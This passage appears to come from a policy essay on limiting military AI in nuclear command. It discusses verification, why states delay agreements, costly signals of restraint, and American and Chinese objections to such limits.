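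The difficulty of verification matters less for some promises than for others. Leaders rarely want to let a machine start a nuclear war, so a promise not to do so is close to the assurance game, where each side will hold back if it trusts the other to. Perry World House notes that governments have found this use of AI relatively easy to disavow, although they have made no formal commitment to renounce it. Limits on AI in warning, targeting or the search for submarines are closer to the prisoner's dilemma, because cheating could bring a real military advantage. These limits would do more to reduce the danger, and they most need verification.

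Kimball has proposed a freeze on long-range launchers. He counts fewer than 800 each in the United States and Russia, an estimated 550 in China (including empty silos), and 96 in Britain and France together. Each country could check most of these launchers with its own satellites.

### Why states wait, and how fast armies change

In *The Opacity Trap* (2026), the political scientist Justin Key Canfil examines why states wait to govern new technologies. Perry World House cites him on the wish to stay flexible while a technology is new. This wish can prevent an agreement that would benefit both sides. Suppose a limit is worth 2 to each of two rivals. Without it, the one that turns out to be ahead gains 10 and the other loses 8. If each has an even chance of being ahead, having no limit is worth 1 on average, so both should sign. But if each believes it has a 60 per cent chance, which can't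 be true of both, having no limit appears to be worth 2.8 to each, and neither signs.

Once it is clear who is ahead, the leader has even less reason to accept a limit that would let its rival catch up, as the 1970 talks on multiple-warhead missiles showed. A government that wants a limit on military AI should therefore probably seek one while both sides are still unsure who is ahead.

People who want to wait also argue that AI changes too quickly for any agreement to stay relevant. Perry World House disagrees, because armed forces take years to fit new software into training, doctrine and routine. It thinks this pace matters more than how fast laboratories improve AI, so an agreement made now could still shape how nuclear forces use it. The institute adds that commercial standards and tests for AI are already partly public, so governments can refer to them without revealing secret programmes.

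This seems right about nuclear command, where a mistake would be so damaging that officers have good reason to adopt AI slowly, but it is less convincing about the rest of the military. The Pentagon now treats slow adoption as a problem, and it used AI to help choose thousands of targets in Iran. If the conventional and nuclear systems share networks, nuclear command may end up with software that the faster-moving conventional forces chose.

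### How to show restraint

A promise that carries no expense or penalty is weak evidence of a government's intentions, since a government planning to break it would make it too. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University, applies the theory of *costly signals* to AI. A government can make a promise more credible by making it in front of an audience that would punish it for going back on its word, or by spending money, at the start or year after year, that only makes sense if it intends to keep the promise.

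A law on nuclear command would constrain a president more than a televised remark would. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human accountability and judgement as the American military adopts AI, but Congress has not passed them. A government could also keep funding separate networks, manual controls and enough trained crews to work without AI. A rival's intelligence agencies might be able to confirm some of this, because buildings, cables and people are harder to hide than code.

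Cryptography could help a little. A government could give its rival a digital fingerprint of a program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. An inspector who later examined the program could confirm that it was the same one, but couldn't be sure that the military was running it or had no second program elsewhere.

A government could also let foreign officers watch an exercise in which its own officers reject a false AI warning. The visitors would see what the government means by human control and could ask questions, though they wouldn't learn what its officers would do in a war. The incident channel could carry notices of these exercises, as the risk reduction centres did for missile tests.

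### Objections in Washington and Beijing

Trump said after Shenzhen that "whoever wins SI wins". Anyone who takes that literally has reason to be wary of almost any limit, because losing the race would do more harm than an agreement could prevent. Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage. Bessent said that America must stay ahead, and called Chinese models dangerous because attackers use them. He saw no conflict between staying ahead and the promise on human control, which he said had "nothing to do with competition".

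The better American argument is that an agreement would restrain the more open country more, because its violations are more likely to be discovered. The American military has to answer to Congress and the press, and its officials leak, so somebody might well reveal a secret American violation. The Chinese military is much harder to observe. Suppose the chance of discovering a violation in a given year is 50 per cent for the United States and 10 per cent for China. In the repeated game, the United States would then have enough reason to comply if it valued next year at least 67 per cent as much as this year, while China would have to value it at least 91 per cent as much.

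China also has a military reason to cheat. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an adversary does. Unlike the objectors, Liao wants a clear definition of which decisions people must make, because commanders in a war could otherwise rely on AI's recommendations.

The objection is strong against unverified limits on targeting or surveillance but weak against a ban on automatic launch. The United States doesn't want an automatic launch system, so it would give up nothing by promising not to build one, even if China cheated. An American who favours automatic launch would disagree, but neither party has adopted that policy.

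Chinese officials have their own doubts about American motives. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said in September that some major powers wanted to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly and "digital hegemony". Chinese officials insist that AI safety must not become a pretext for barriers to technology. They have some reason for suspicion, since the United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China partly to keep its lead in AI. If an agreement required China to report where its chips are, that information would help the United States enforce those restrictions.

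The two governments are also organised differently. China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, along with nuclear weapons and missiles. In Washington, the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share the work, and the treasury secretary has announced the results. Bessent's interview shows how easily the subjects get mixed up. He reported the understanding on human control and then said the United States was tightening its chip restrictions, including on Chinese access to computing power abroad.
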